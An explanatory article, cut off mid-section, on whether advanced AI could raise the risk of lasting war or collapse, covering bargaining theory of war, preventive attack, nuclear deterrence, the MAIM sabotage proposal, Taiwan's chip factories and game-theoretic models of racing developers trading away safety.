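# Can advanced AI raise the risk of permanent conflict or societal collapse?

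## What the question asks and why wars start

Scholars of international relations, economists and AI researchers have begun to ask whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could make large wars more likely, prolong wars, or cause societies to break down beyond repair. They worry that states may fight over the technology or with it, and that governments, markets, power grids and other institutions may fail because AI makes it easier to attack them or put them under pressure. AI could also reduce these dangers, for example by helping rivals check that each is keeping to a treaty.

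Advanced AI here means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most cognitive work, as well as the systems of 2026 that approach this level in some fields. This is close to what many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed definition. The papers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, each use their own definition. Most describe a system that does valuable tasks at least as well as a human, across a general range of subjects and with some autonomy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI more strictly, as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and uses "superintelligence"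 for AI far beyond that level.

The AI systems of late 2026 are uneven in ability. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new leading models within ten days of each other in November, according to *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup on the trade blog TecAdmin. Anthropic sells one of its models as Claude Fable 5.2, for general use, and as Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and goes mainly to organisations Anthropic has vetted. On the company's own test of rediscovering known software flaws, Mythos found about 10 percent more than the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) compared the November models on 206 tasks in eleven fields, including cybersecurity, biology and chip design. They ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, although it did badly at software engineering.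 In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi found that Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what its user wanted, which would be a serious weakness in a system that advises a general. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) report that AI can now predict world events about as accurately as experts do.

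### Four things that AI could change

Lasting conflict is organised violence that continues for a generation or more, or armed rivalry that keeps returning to violence over that time. Societal collapse occurs when a society loses a large part of its institutions, economic complexity or population over a wide area within a few decades, and the loss endures. Either is permanent only if it continues indefinitely, because nobody remains able and willing to end it or the means of recovery are gone.

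The Thirty Years' War of 1618–1648 shows how different these ideas are. It began as a dispute over the Bohemian throne and drew in all the major European powers. Some German regions lost as much as 70 percent of their people. It was a lasting conflict, and the worst-hit districts came close to collapse, but the war ended and the German lands recovered.

So it helps to ask separately whether AI affects the start of a conflict or breakdown, its size, its length, and the recovery afterwards. Size depends on escalation, a rise in a conflict's intensity or scope. One possible cause is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Length may depend on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. These might let a government keep fighting after it has run short of soldiers. Recovery depends on what survives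 and on whether the new situation has become a lock-in, a state of affairs that is extremely hard to change, which could be a stable peace or a tyranny.

The risk can fall at one of these points and still rise overall. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a war has a 10 percent chance of starting, a 20 percent chance of becoming very large if it starts, and a 5 percent chance of leaving no recovery if it becomes very large. Multiplying these gives a 0.1 percent chance of permanent ruin. If AI halved the first number and tripled the last, wars would be rarer, but the chance of permanent ruin would rise to 0.15 percent. The stages do not always follow this sequence, since a civil war can last for decades without growing large.

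### The puzzle of costly war

Most of the ways AI could start a war work through older causes, for which political scientists have a standard model. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon started from the fact that war destroys lives and wealth on both sides. Both governments would therefore have been better off agreeing beforehand to whatever division of territory or influence the war produces. Fearon sought to explain why they fight instead.

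Imagine that states A and B dispute a territory, and count the whole of it as 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p and B wins everything with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A an amount a and costs B an amount b, in the same units as the territory. The model then runs as follows:

- War is worth p − a to A, on average. A therefore prefers any peaceful share larger than p − a.
- War is worth 1 − p − b to B. If A peacefully holds a share x, B keeps 1 − x, and B prefers this to war whenever x is smaller than p + b.
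- Every division that gives A between p − a and p + b is better for both than fighting.

The peaceful settlements that both sides prefer to fighting make up the bargaining range. If A has a 60 percent chance of winning (p = 0.6) and each side's costs are 0.1, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. A will accept any share above 0.5, and B will concede any share below 0.7. If A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.4, each is 0.1 better off than if they had fought. The width of the range is always a + b, the total cost of the war. If A were stronger, it would get a larger share of the territory, but its strength alone would not rule out a deal.

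The result depends on three assumptions: there is some true probability that A would win, leaders do not prefer an all-or-nothing gamble to a certain share of the same average value, and the two sides can divide the stakes finely enough. Fearon thought the second assumption safe for nearly all leaders, with Hitler as a possible exception. If all three hold, explaining a war requires showing what kept the two governments from a deal that offered both of them more, not just that each expected to gain from fighting.

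### Why settlement fails

The first obstacle is that each side has private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at 0.75, while B thinks A's chance is only 0.5. A now holds out for at least 0.65 and B offers at most 0.6, so no deal is acceptable to both. In general, this happens when A's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds B's estimate of that chance by more than the total cost of war.

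Honest talk would close the gap, but each side has reasons not to be honest. A weak state gains by bluffing, and a strong one may need to hide the source of its strength. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how far its own army had improved. But telling the Russians this would not have helped. They would have had no reason to believe a mere announcement, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have spoiled the plan.

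War can also follow when the two sides agree about relative strength but one is unsure how costly the other would find fighting. In the example with p = 0.6 and a = 0.1, A might think there is a 60 percent chance that war would cost B 0.3 and a 40 percent chance that it would cost B only 0.1. If A can make only one demand, B will accept just under 0.7 in either case. B will accept a demand for just under 0.9 only if its cost is high, and otherwise there is a war worth 0.5 to A. The larger demand still yields A about 0.74 on average, so a rational A makes it and accepts a 40 percent risk of war.

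AI could make this worse because outsiders can estimate a data centre's size from satellite images but cannot easily see what algorithms it runs, according to the forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*. AI could also help, because it may be less prone to the mental limits and emotions that lead people to misjudge an opponent, as Rendall and colleagues note. But the forum post also says that transparency would raise the risk of war if a government became more alarmed on learning how far a rival's AI had advanced, which it might. Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects the danger to be greatest during a long period before AGI when nobody knows who has what.

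Even when both sides have full information, a deal can fail because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it. This is called a commitment problem. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a shoot-out, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff to enforce the peace, neither can make a believable promise not to shoot.

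A large advantage from striking first puts states in a similar position. In the earlier example, if A's chance of winning is 0.65 when it attacks first and 0.55 when B does, a deal must give A at least 0.55 to keep it from attacking and no more than 0.65 to keep B from attacking. This halves the bargaining range. If the two chances are 0.7 and 0.5, both limits are 0.6 and no stable deal remains. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages are often large enough to eliminate all stable deals, and observed that even the leaders of July 1914, who had extreme views about the value of attacking first, did not reason this way. He thought it more plausible that a narrow bargaining range makes other disagreements harder to settle.

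When power shifts between states, the rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future strength. This commitment problem can lead to preventive war, in which a state attacks now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. AI could worsen the problem if one country seemed about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals, because nobody could then hold that country to its earlier promises. AI might ease the problem if it produced reliable lie detection for the leaders who sign treaties, or if the most capable systems refused to help their own governments subdue other states. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* proposes both as subjects for research. Neither remedy is available yet, and for the second to work, a foreign government would have to believe that its rival's systems would refuse, when it has little reason to trust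 how they were trained.

Some stakes seem impossible to share, such as a throne or a holy site. Fearon accepted that indivisible stakes could logically explain war but thought the explanation weak, because states can pay each other, trade one issue for another, or even draw lots. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and Mafia families have used lotteries to divide up construction contracts. He suspected that when governments fail to find such a compromise, domestic politics is usually the reason. Powell (2006) went further and argued that indivisibility is not a separate cause and that such cases are really commitment problems. His view fits AI well. World leadership in AI could look like a prize that only one state can hold. The wealth that AI might create would give the winner far more to compensate the other states with, but they could not make the winner pay.

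### Fear, blame and error

Two further causes of conflict fit the model less well. One is the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to protect itself make others less safe and provoke a response. John Herz and Robert Jervis developed the idea during the Cold War. Fearon accepted that the dilemma may well foster arms races but objected that it does not by itself explain war, because two frightened states still have a bargaining range and reasons to look for it. AI could worsen the dilemma because, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, its civilian and military uses are often identical in function. A rival therefore cannot easily tell a commercial project from a weapons programme. But Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI could help to monitor arms control agreements, which would let states show that their intentions were defensive.

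The model also treats each state as a single person who suffers the whole cost of a war. Real leaders may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. Fearon considered this very important in practice but left it out of his analysis. In the model, the bargaining range shrinks when the costs that leaders feel become smaller. If a and b fall from 0.1 to 0.02, the range shrinks from 0.5–0.7 to 0.58–0.62, and a disagreement of only five percentage points about who would win is enough that no settlement looks better than war to both sides. The national security experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed feared that AI would reduce the costs leaders feel by lowering the political cost of war and making it seem riskless. AI could also help the public resist a war if trustworthy forecasts of its cost reached legislators and voters before the decision, though a government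 determined to fight could ignore or suppress them.

Leaders also make mistakes, and AI advice could correct some of them or add new ones. Even with a complete list of causes, no one could predict which dispute will turn violent. *War Is in the Error Term*, an article on Fearon's theory, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so the start of any particular war is partly a matter of chance. If that is right, researchers can at most show that AI makes war more or less likely.

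### Nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons make the damage from war far greater than the value of almost anything two states could fight over. Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect a response that would outweigh any gain. Between nuclear powers, it depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. If both sides have this ability, neither can gain by striking first. Submarines help provide it because an enemy cannot destroy them without finding them, and Pruet and colleagues stress that their value as a deterrent rests on the difficulty of detecting them. Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear power has a strong reason to strike first or to build up its forces hurriedly. It depends as much on what states believe as on the weapons they have. As Karl Mueller argues in the collection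 by Kreps and colleagues, a state that fears a rival will soon be able to disarm it may attack even if the rival could never have disarmed it.

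## Attacking a rival before it gains a decisive AI advantage

A government that expects a rival to become much stronger may choose preventive war. Game Theory 101's *Preventive War* distinguishes this from preemptive war, in which a state attacks because striking first brings an advantage. Writers on AI often say "preemptive" when they mean "preventive".

### When waiting is worse than fighting

In a simple version of the model in Robert Powell's 2006 article, two states divide a prize that yields benefits worth 1 in each period, such as a year. The rising state would win a war fought today with probability p1, and a war fought in any later period with probability p2. A war permanently decides who gets the prize, but each side loses c in that period and every later one, for example through ruined cities and lost trade. A benefit of 1 next period is worth d today, so receiving 1 every period,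 starting today, is worth 1/(1 − d).

The declining state has two options:

- If it attacks now, it expects 1 − p1 − c per period, or (1 − p1 − c)/(1 − d) in total.
- If it waits, the rising state can offer it at most the whole prize for one period, worth 1. After that, the rising state uses its new strength and leaves it only what it could get by fighting, 1 − p2 − c per period. The total is 1 + d(1 − p2 − c)/(1 − d).

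The first total is larger when d·p2 − p1 > c(1 − d). The left side grows with the size of the shift, and the right side is the extra cost of fighting one period sooner.

With d = 0.9 and c = 0.1, suppose the rising state's chance of winning jumps from 0.4 to 0.9. Attacking is then worth 5 to the declining state and waiting is worth 1, so the commitment problem rules out a deal and the declining state attacks. If the chance rises only to 0.45, waiting is worth 5.05 and peace holds.

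How large a shift causes war depends on how much the rising state later demands. Suppose its chance of winning a war starts at 0.4. If it later takes all it can, a rise to about 0.46 is enough to cause war. If it leaves the declining state all the gains from avoiding war, the chance must rise to about 0.66. A single jump to 0.9 causes war in both cases. But if the chance rises from 0.4 to 0.9 in ten steps of 0.05, the declining state never attacks, because at each step the rising state can offer enough to make waiting worthwhile. The speed of an AI transition could therefore matter as much as its final result.

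### What nuclear retaliation changes

The formula holds only while a later war would still be worth something to the declining state. Once the cost of that war exceeds what the state could expect to win, it does better to give in and get nothing. With a jump from 0.4 to 0.9, attacking stops being worthwhile when c reaches 0.5. If c exceeds 1, the value of the whole prize, even immediate surrender is better than attacking, whatever the odds of winning. Nuclear retaliation would normally put c far above 1.

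Nuclear deterrence protects strongly against open war but less well against a limited attack. Suppose a government counts nuclear war as a loss ten times the size of the prize, but thinks a cyberattack on a data centre has only a 1 percent chance of leading to one. The nuclear danger then adds an expected loss of only a tenth of the prize's value. Leaders who fear for their state's survival may also value the prize far more highly. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) warns that a government facing such a threat could decide that the risk of nuclear escalation is worth taking.

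A decisive strategic advantage would make p2 very large. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue others without disturbing nuclear deterrence, perhaps through a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also overturn the nuclear balance, leaving its rivals at its mercy.

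There are good reasons to doubt that AI would bring such an advantage. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even a huge economic and industrial lead would not let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival, or give it much power to coerce one. The lead may also be short. An article on the website Lawfare points out that weapons spread quickly between countries even before the digital era, and that AI capabilities should spread faster still because software is easier to copy. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes the competition as a long effort to put AI to use across the economy, with no point at which one country wins. If these writers are right, the real p2 is much lower than talk of a race implies, but leaders will act on the p2 they believe in.

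### Past decisions to strike or hold back

Germany in 1914 is the standard example of a preventive motive for war. Russia had adopted a programme to enlarge its peacetime army by about 40 percent by 1917. The German foreign secretary later said that Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff, told him in spring 1914 that Germany could still win a war but might not be able to in two or three years. Even so, German leaders insisted on letting Russia mobilise first, so that Russia would take the blame. Germany lost the war, and about two million of its soldiers died. Historians still disagree about how much fear of Russia influenced Germany's decision to go to war.

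Many other power shifts have passed peacefully. In *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, Lee compared twelve of them among great powers between 1860 and 1945. In the large majority, the declining state's military strategy correctly predicted whether war broke out. War was likely if that state planned a campaign of rapid manoeuvre, and unlikely if it expected a slow war of attrition. In 1914, for example, Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks. Twelve cases are not many, but if the pattern holds, AI is most dangerous where it makes a short attack with few losses look possible.

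The United States considered a preventive attack on China's nuclear programme and decided against it. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether the Soviet Union would help to stop the programme, or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000) describes these events using declassified records. A State Department study in 1964 concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance enough to justify the risks of an attack, and in September President Johnson's senior advisers rejected an unprovoked strike. In the model's terms, they thought the shift in power would be small and the harm from an attack would be large. China tested a bomb on 16 October 1964, seven weeks after American intelligence had judged that a test would probably not come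 before the end of the year, so a government relying on that estimate to time a last-minute strike would have acted too late.

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), concluded that the raid turned an unfocused Iraqi nuclear effort into a determined, secret weapons programme. Khidir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected, said that the programme's staff grew from about 400 to 7,000, though other Iraqi scientists have disputed much of his testimony. International inspectors uncovered the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. Powell's model assumes that a war settles the dispute, but a raid may only delay the shift in power and make it harder to detect.

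In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another country's nuclear facilities. They found that this was more likely when the two countries had already fought each other, when the country with the programme was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policy interests diverged. If AI follows the same pattern, a British or Japanese breakthrough would alarm US officials far less than a Chinese one. The comparison is limited because the possible targets in these cases were trying to get their first nuclear weapons, while China and the United States already have large arsenals.

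### What leaders would have to believe

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, apply the theory directly to AGI. The newsletter Import AI quotes the four variables in RAND's published version of their study:

- the kind of power shift that leaders expect;
- how well different preventive strategies would work;
- what those strategies would cost;
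- how inevitable leaders think conflict with the rival is.

According to the study, an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Burdette and Demelash consider war unlikely in absolute terms, but they find that a state is more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. A state that alone has AGI is at the height of its strength and can expect to lose its advantage as others catch up. The most dangerous time may therefore come after the first country has developed AGI.

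Leaders' beliefs about the pace of progress matter more than the actual pace, as Karl Mueller stresses in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. A RAND exercise provides some evidence for this. Participants had to recommend how the US government should respond to the arrival of AGI, and *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. Participants didn't face the consequences of a real attack, so the exercise may overstate how boldly officials would act.

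These beliefs do not seem common among influential people today. Mazarr (2026), in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writes that US officials assume their country is ahead and can stay ahead, and that by most accounts Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Mueller adds that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then copy them, in which case it would want to spy on American laboratories rather than attack them.

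The risk of a preventive attack also depends on whether a rival can see the shift coming. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro observed in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that most large and rapid power shifts come from military investment, which a state chooses to make. If others can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace holds. But a state that can hide its investment may be tempted to build in secret and reveal the result once it is complete. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence of a buildup. Their example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

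Such mistakes can be rational in the earlier example. If the two sides split the savings from peace equally, peace is worth 6 to the declining state when the rival has no secret project. Waiting is worth only 1.5 if the rival is secretly raising its chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.9. An attack is worth 5 in both cases. The declining state therefore does better by attacking once it thinks the chance of a secret project is above 22 percent, and near that threshold more than three in four attacks would hit a rival that had no project. Better monitoring, possibly with the help of AI, would prevent many of these mistakes. It would also expose real projects, but if Debs and Monteiro are right, few governments would start one that they expected others to see.

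### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to use the threat of preventive attack to create stability. They call their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to build superintelligence that would let it dominate its rivals, they would sabotage the project. Their methods would range from secretly degrading a training run (the long computation that produces a model) to cyberattacks and, finally, missile strikes on data centres.

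Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage is credible because rivals have reason to fear a state that builds superintelligence, whether it loses control of the system and endangers everyone or keeps control and dominates everyone else. A state that expects sabotage should see no point in trying. The researchers propose that governments keep the arrangement stable by agreeing on which actions would bring which responses, building data centres far from cities, and allowing some inspection inside them. They believe the AI powers are already in this position, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), because sabotage is fairly easy.

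Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr replied within days in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), and Mazarr later restated their main objections. They argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Progress towards superintelligence has no obvious threshold at which to attack, they said, and intelligence about it would rarely be reliable enough to justify a war. A state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could then block the attack, which gives it a reason to hurry. They also predicted that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, ready to strike on ambiguous signs.

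The main criticism in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) is that a rival's progress is hard to see. By Debs and Monteiro's reasoning, this is a serious weakness, because the threat of attack keeps the peace only when rivals can see the investment, and they cannot easily see better algorithms.

Covert sabotage is also hard to trace. A missile strike would be obvious, as Mueller notes, but a state could hide its part in a cyberattack, an assassination or the sabotage of equipment, so the victim would not know whom to punish. Sabotage that makes a training run fail might also look like an accident, in which case it would deter nobody. The opposite error is worse, because a government that mistook a real accident for sabotage might retaliate against an innocent state.

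*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that once AI projects can resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals can only threaten them with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. MAIM therefore requires AI projects to stay somewhat vulnerable, but their owners have every reason to protect them from thieves and spies.

Mazarr's most fundamental objection is that MAIM reverses Cold War deterrence, because stability would depend on each side being ready to strike first. *AI deterrence is our best option* (2025) argues in reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival gained an insurmountable lead, so the impulse to sabotage will exist whatever anyone proposes, and stabilising measures can only channel it. This is a fair defence of agreed responses and remote data centres, which would help in any crisis, but a weaker defence of announcing the threat as policy, because doing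 so commits a government to act on evidence that may be poor.

### Taiwan's chip factories

AI raises the stakes over Taiwan, a more familiar flashpoint. Most advanced AI chips come from a supply chain that runs through American designers such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, so a blockade or invasion of the island would slow American AI without an attack on American soil. Mueller points out that the United States or China might also attack the other's AI sector to weaken or coerce it during a war over Taiwan, even if AI had not caused the war.

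Dependence on Taiwan also gives both countries a reason to avoid fighting there. US export controls weaken that reason for China, because it loses less if factories there stop making chips it cannot freely buy. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make more of its own advanced chips so that a crisis over Taiwan would do it less harm. China could then gain less by attacking the factories, but the United States would also lose less by not defending them. Miles Brundage, a contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that countries may have less incentive to negotiate about AI if the world splits into two chip supply chains.

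### Whether a faster transition is safer

In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that a quick move to AGI could be safer than a slow one because it would shorten the uncertain period that she fears most. She cites the early Cold War, from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She suggests that AGI might also help by letting leaders simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions. Her argument holds only if governments can track each other's progress through signs such as published test results and the size of computing facilities. She also admits that a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive could put itself at a disadvantage.

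Brundage thinks the speed of AI progress is itself dangerous. In 2025, he predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. The Cold War powers had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction, hold talks and build trust between their militaries. He argues that AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months, which might push a frightened government to strike on incomplete information.

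Powell's model, in which a rise in power leads to war if it is sudden but not if it is gradual, supports Brundage on speed. Debs and Monteiro's work supports Kreps on visibility. A slow, visible transition would be safest, so Kreps's case for speed is convincing only if a slow transition would have to be secret. Competition makes secrecy more tempting at any speed, so she would need to explain why governments in a hurry would agree to be monitored.

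Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, through many small steps that come unevenly across different fields. He thinks many of its advantages will take years to become useful because scientists must test discoveries and factories must make products. If he is right, no single step would justify a war. But if AI systems begin to improve themselves quickly, the steps could become much larger, which would make his argument much weaker.

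### Restraint and riding out the transition

Several proposals from 2026 aim to remove the motive for attack. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would never threaten their survival, even if it gained AI that made it easy to do so. They describe costly signals, such as a public promise that would damage the country's reputation if broken, and "foreclosure guarantees", which are steps that would make it very difficult or impossible for the United States to overpower its rivals.

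Patell and Guest acknowledge that a penalty for breaking a promise deters only if it exceeds the gain, and the gain from world dominance could be enormous. If AI made the United States vastly richer, a fine that seems huge today might be trivial by then. Rivals may also trust the current president but fear the next one. Voters might not punish a leader who broke a promise to a foreign adversary and gained something by it. Practical options include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how AI models behave, and changing who may authorise the use of powerful systems. Foreign governments would still need a way to check that these rules were in force.

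Imperfect restraint can still prevent a war. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that decisive advantage is possible, a 60 percent chance that the United States would get it first, and an 80 percent chance that it would then use it. Multiplying these gives a 24 percent chance that the United States gains and uses a decisive advantage, just above the 22 percent threshold in the earlier example. If American promises and safeguards lower the last figure to 60 percent, the overall chance falls to 18 percent and the rival no longer attacks. This is why Patell and Guest think restraint is more feasible when rivals are uncertain than when they are sure of American dominance.

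Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. He also recommends better intelligence, continued investment to avoid falling far behind, and above all resilience. For AI companies, resilience means dispersing, hiding and hardening their facilities. For society at large, it includes stronger cybersecurity and plans to keep essential services running after an attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a similar plan, which also doesn't depend on winning the AI race or slowing it down. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons as they appear, so that it can survive the transition whoever leads it.

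In Powell's model, a country that can withstand a stronger rival faces a lower p2 and has less reason to attack. Its protected data centres are also a less attractive target. As Mueller acknowledges, the country must pay for this protection early, and protecting most of its AI industry may gain it little if an attacker can still reach the weakest part. Strong defences also deter an attack only if trying it has some downside for the attacker, and a cyberattack can have so little downside that a state may try one with little hope of success.

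Resilience also conflicts with MAIM, because dispersed and hardened data centres are harder to sabotage. A country that builds them could therefore look as if it were preparing its own bid for dominance. Whether governments should build them depends on which they fear more, attacks on AI projects or an AI project that nobody can stop.

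## Racing to build advanced AI

Competition can produce an AI system that nobody can stop, even when no government plans to attack another. A developer that skips some testing or safeguards is the only one to gain from finishing sooner, perhaps through a dominant market position or a military lead, but everyone suffers if its system then causes a disaster. A developer that weighs only its own gains and losses will therefore take more risk than is good for the world. This could lead to an accident large enough to bring down institutions, and the rivalry might also make war between the competing states more likely.

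### Why rivals cut corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this reasoning into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and four quantities describe the race:

- The number of teams is n.
- Capability is a team's skill at building AI, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ.
- Safety, s, is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
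- Enmity, e, is how much a team minds a rival's success. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

"Racing to the Precipice" models a race in which each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). A team's score is its capability, which ranges from 0 to µ, minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's works, where e is the level of enmity between teams, and 0 if there is a disaster. When µ is large, capability mostly decides the race, but when it is small, a team can win by skipping precautions.

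Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level, s, by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and beating a rival is worth s × e, where e is the level of enmity. But with n teams, the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case lowering its safety makes a disaster slightly more likely. The gain and loss balance when s = µ/(e × n). If that figure is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. More teams and more enmity both lead to less safety.

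If the teams know everyone's capability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by the teams' enmity. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own precautions far enough to overtake it. With enmity at 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster.

With µ set at 1.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

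| | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk of disaster, but they can lower it when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field. With enmity at 0.5 and µ (the importance of capability) at 4, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

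The finding that knowing rivals' capabilities increases danger is harder to reconcile with Debs and Monteiro's work, in which visible investment helps keep the peace. Both could be right, since openness might make a rival less likely to attack but also make teams in a close race more reckless. However, the teams in the model see only each other's capabilities and cannot make binding agreements. Openness about precautions, with a penalty for skimping on them, could make teams less reckless.

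According to Rendall and colleagues, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner urged the United States in June 2024 to stay well ahead so that it could use part of its lead to improve safety. The model gives this argument some support, because a leader with a bigger margin chooses more safety. But capability in the model is a matter of luck, so the model leaves out the risks a country takes to build its lead and how its rival responds. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner seems to assume that China would not start a preventive war and that the US government would care enough about safety to use its lead that way.

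### When caution can last

The RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race between two countries. Each country either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates by giving less priority to reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as loss of control, misuse or conflict between great powers.

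Suppose A is 10, B is 2, and a cautious country has a 25 percent chance of beating one that accelerates. If both are cautious, each has an even chance of winning and expects 6. What happens next depends on the shared cost:

- If c is 1, a country that accelerates alone expects 7, so it is tempted to do so. Its cautious rival expects 3 and could get 5 by accelerating too. Both accelerate and end up with 5 each, although both would have preferred 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma.
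- If c is 3, a country that accelerates alone expects only 5, so two cautious countries have no reason to change. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate gets 1 by staying cautious and 3 by joining in. Mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both equilibria.

In general, if x is the cautious country's chance of winning against one that accelerates, the prisoner's dilemma arises when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than the shared cost, c. When c is higher than that, each government still needs to believe that the other also fears a disaster and is acting on that fear. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation requires ways to share information and verify commitments.

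In the basic model, a second racing country adds no further danger, an assumption listed among the model's limitations. If one hurried project instead lowered each country's payoff by 3 and two lowered it by 6, a country with a racing rival would get 0 by racing too and 1 by staying cautious. Mutual caution would then be the only equilibrium. Two hurried projects probably bring more chances of an accident than one, so the basic model may make racing look harder to escape than it is.

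In a longer version of the game, AGI may arrive in any round, and until then both countries earn returns from ordinary AI. Suppose c is 1 and mutual caution earns a country 0.2 more per round than accelerating alone would. If countries must commit to one strategy, caution is stable when AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, but not when the chance is 20 percent. An agreement to go slowly would therefore be easiest to keep while AGI seemed distant.

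### Do arms races cause wars?

The naval race between Britain and Germany is the best-known arms race that ended in war. From 1898, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz built a battle fleet that he hoped would make Britain reluctant to fight Germany. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, which was so much faster and better armed than earlier battleships that they became nearly obsolete. Britain had far more of those older ships than anyone else, so it lost much of its lead. A breakthrough in AI could likewise erode the lead of a country with a large stock of older systems.

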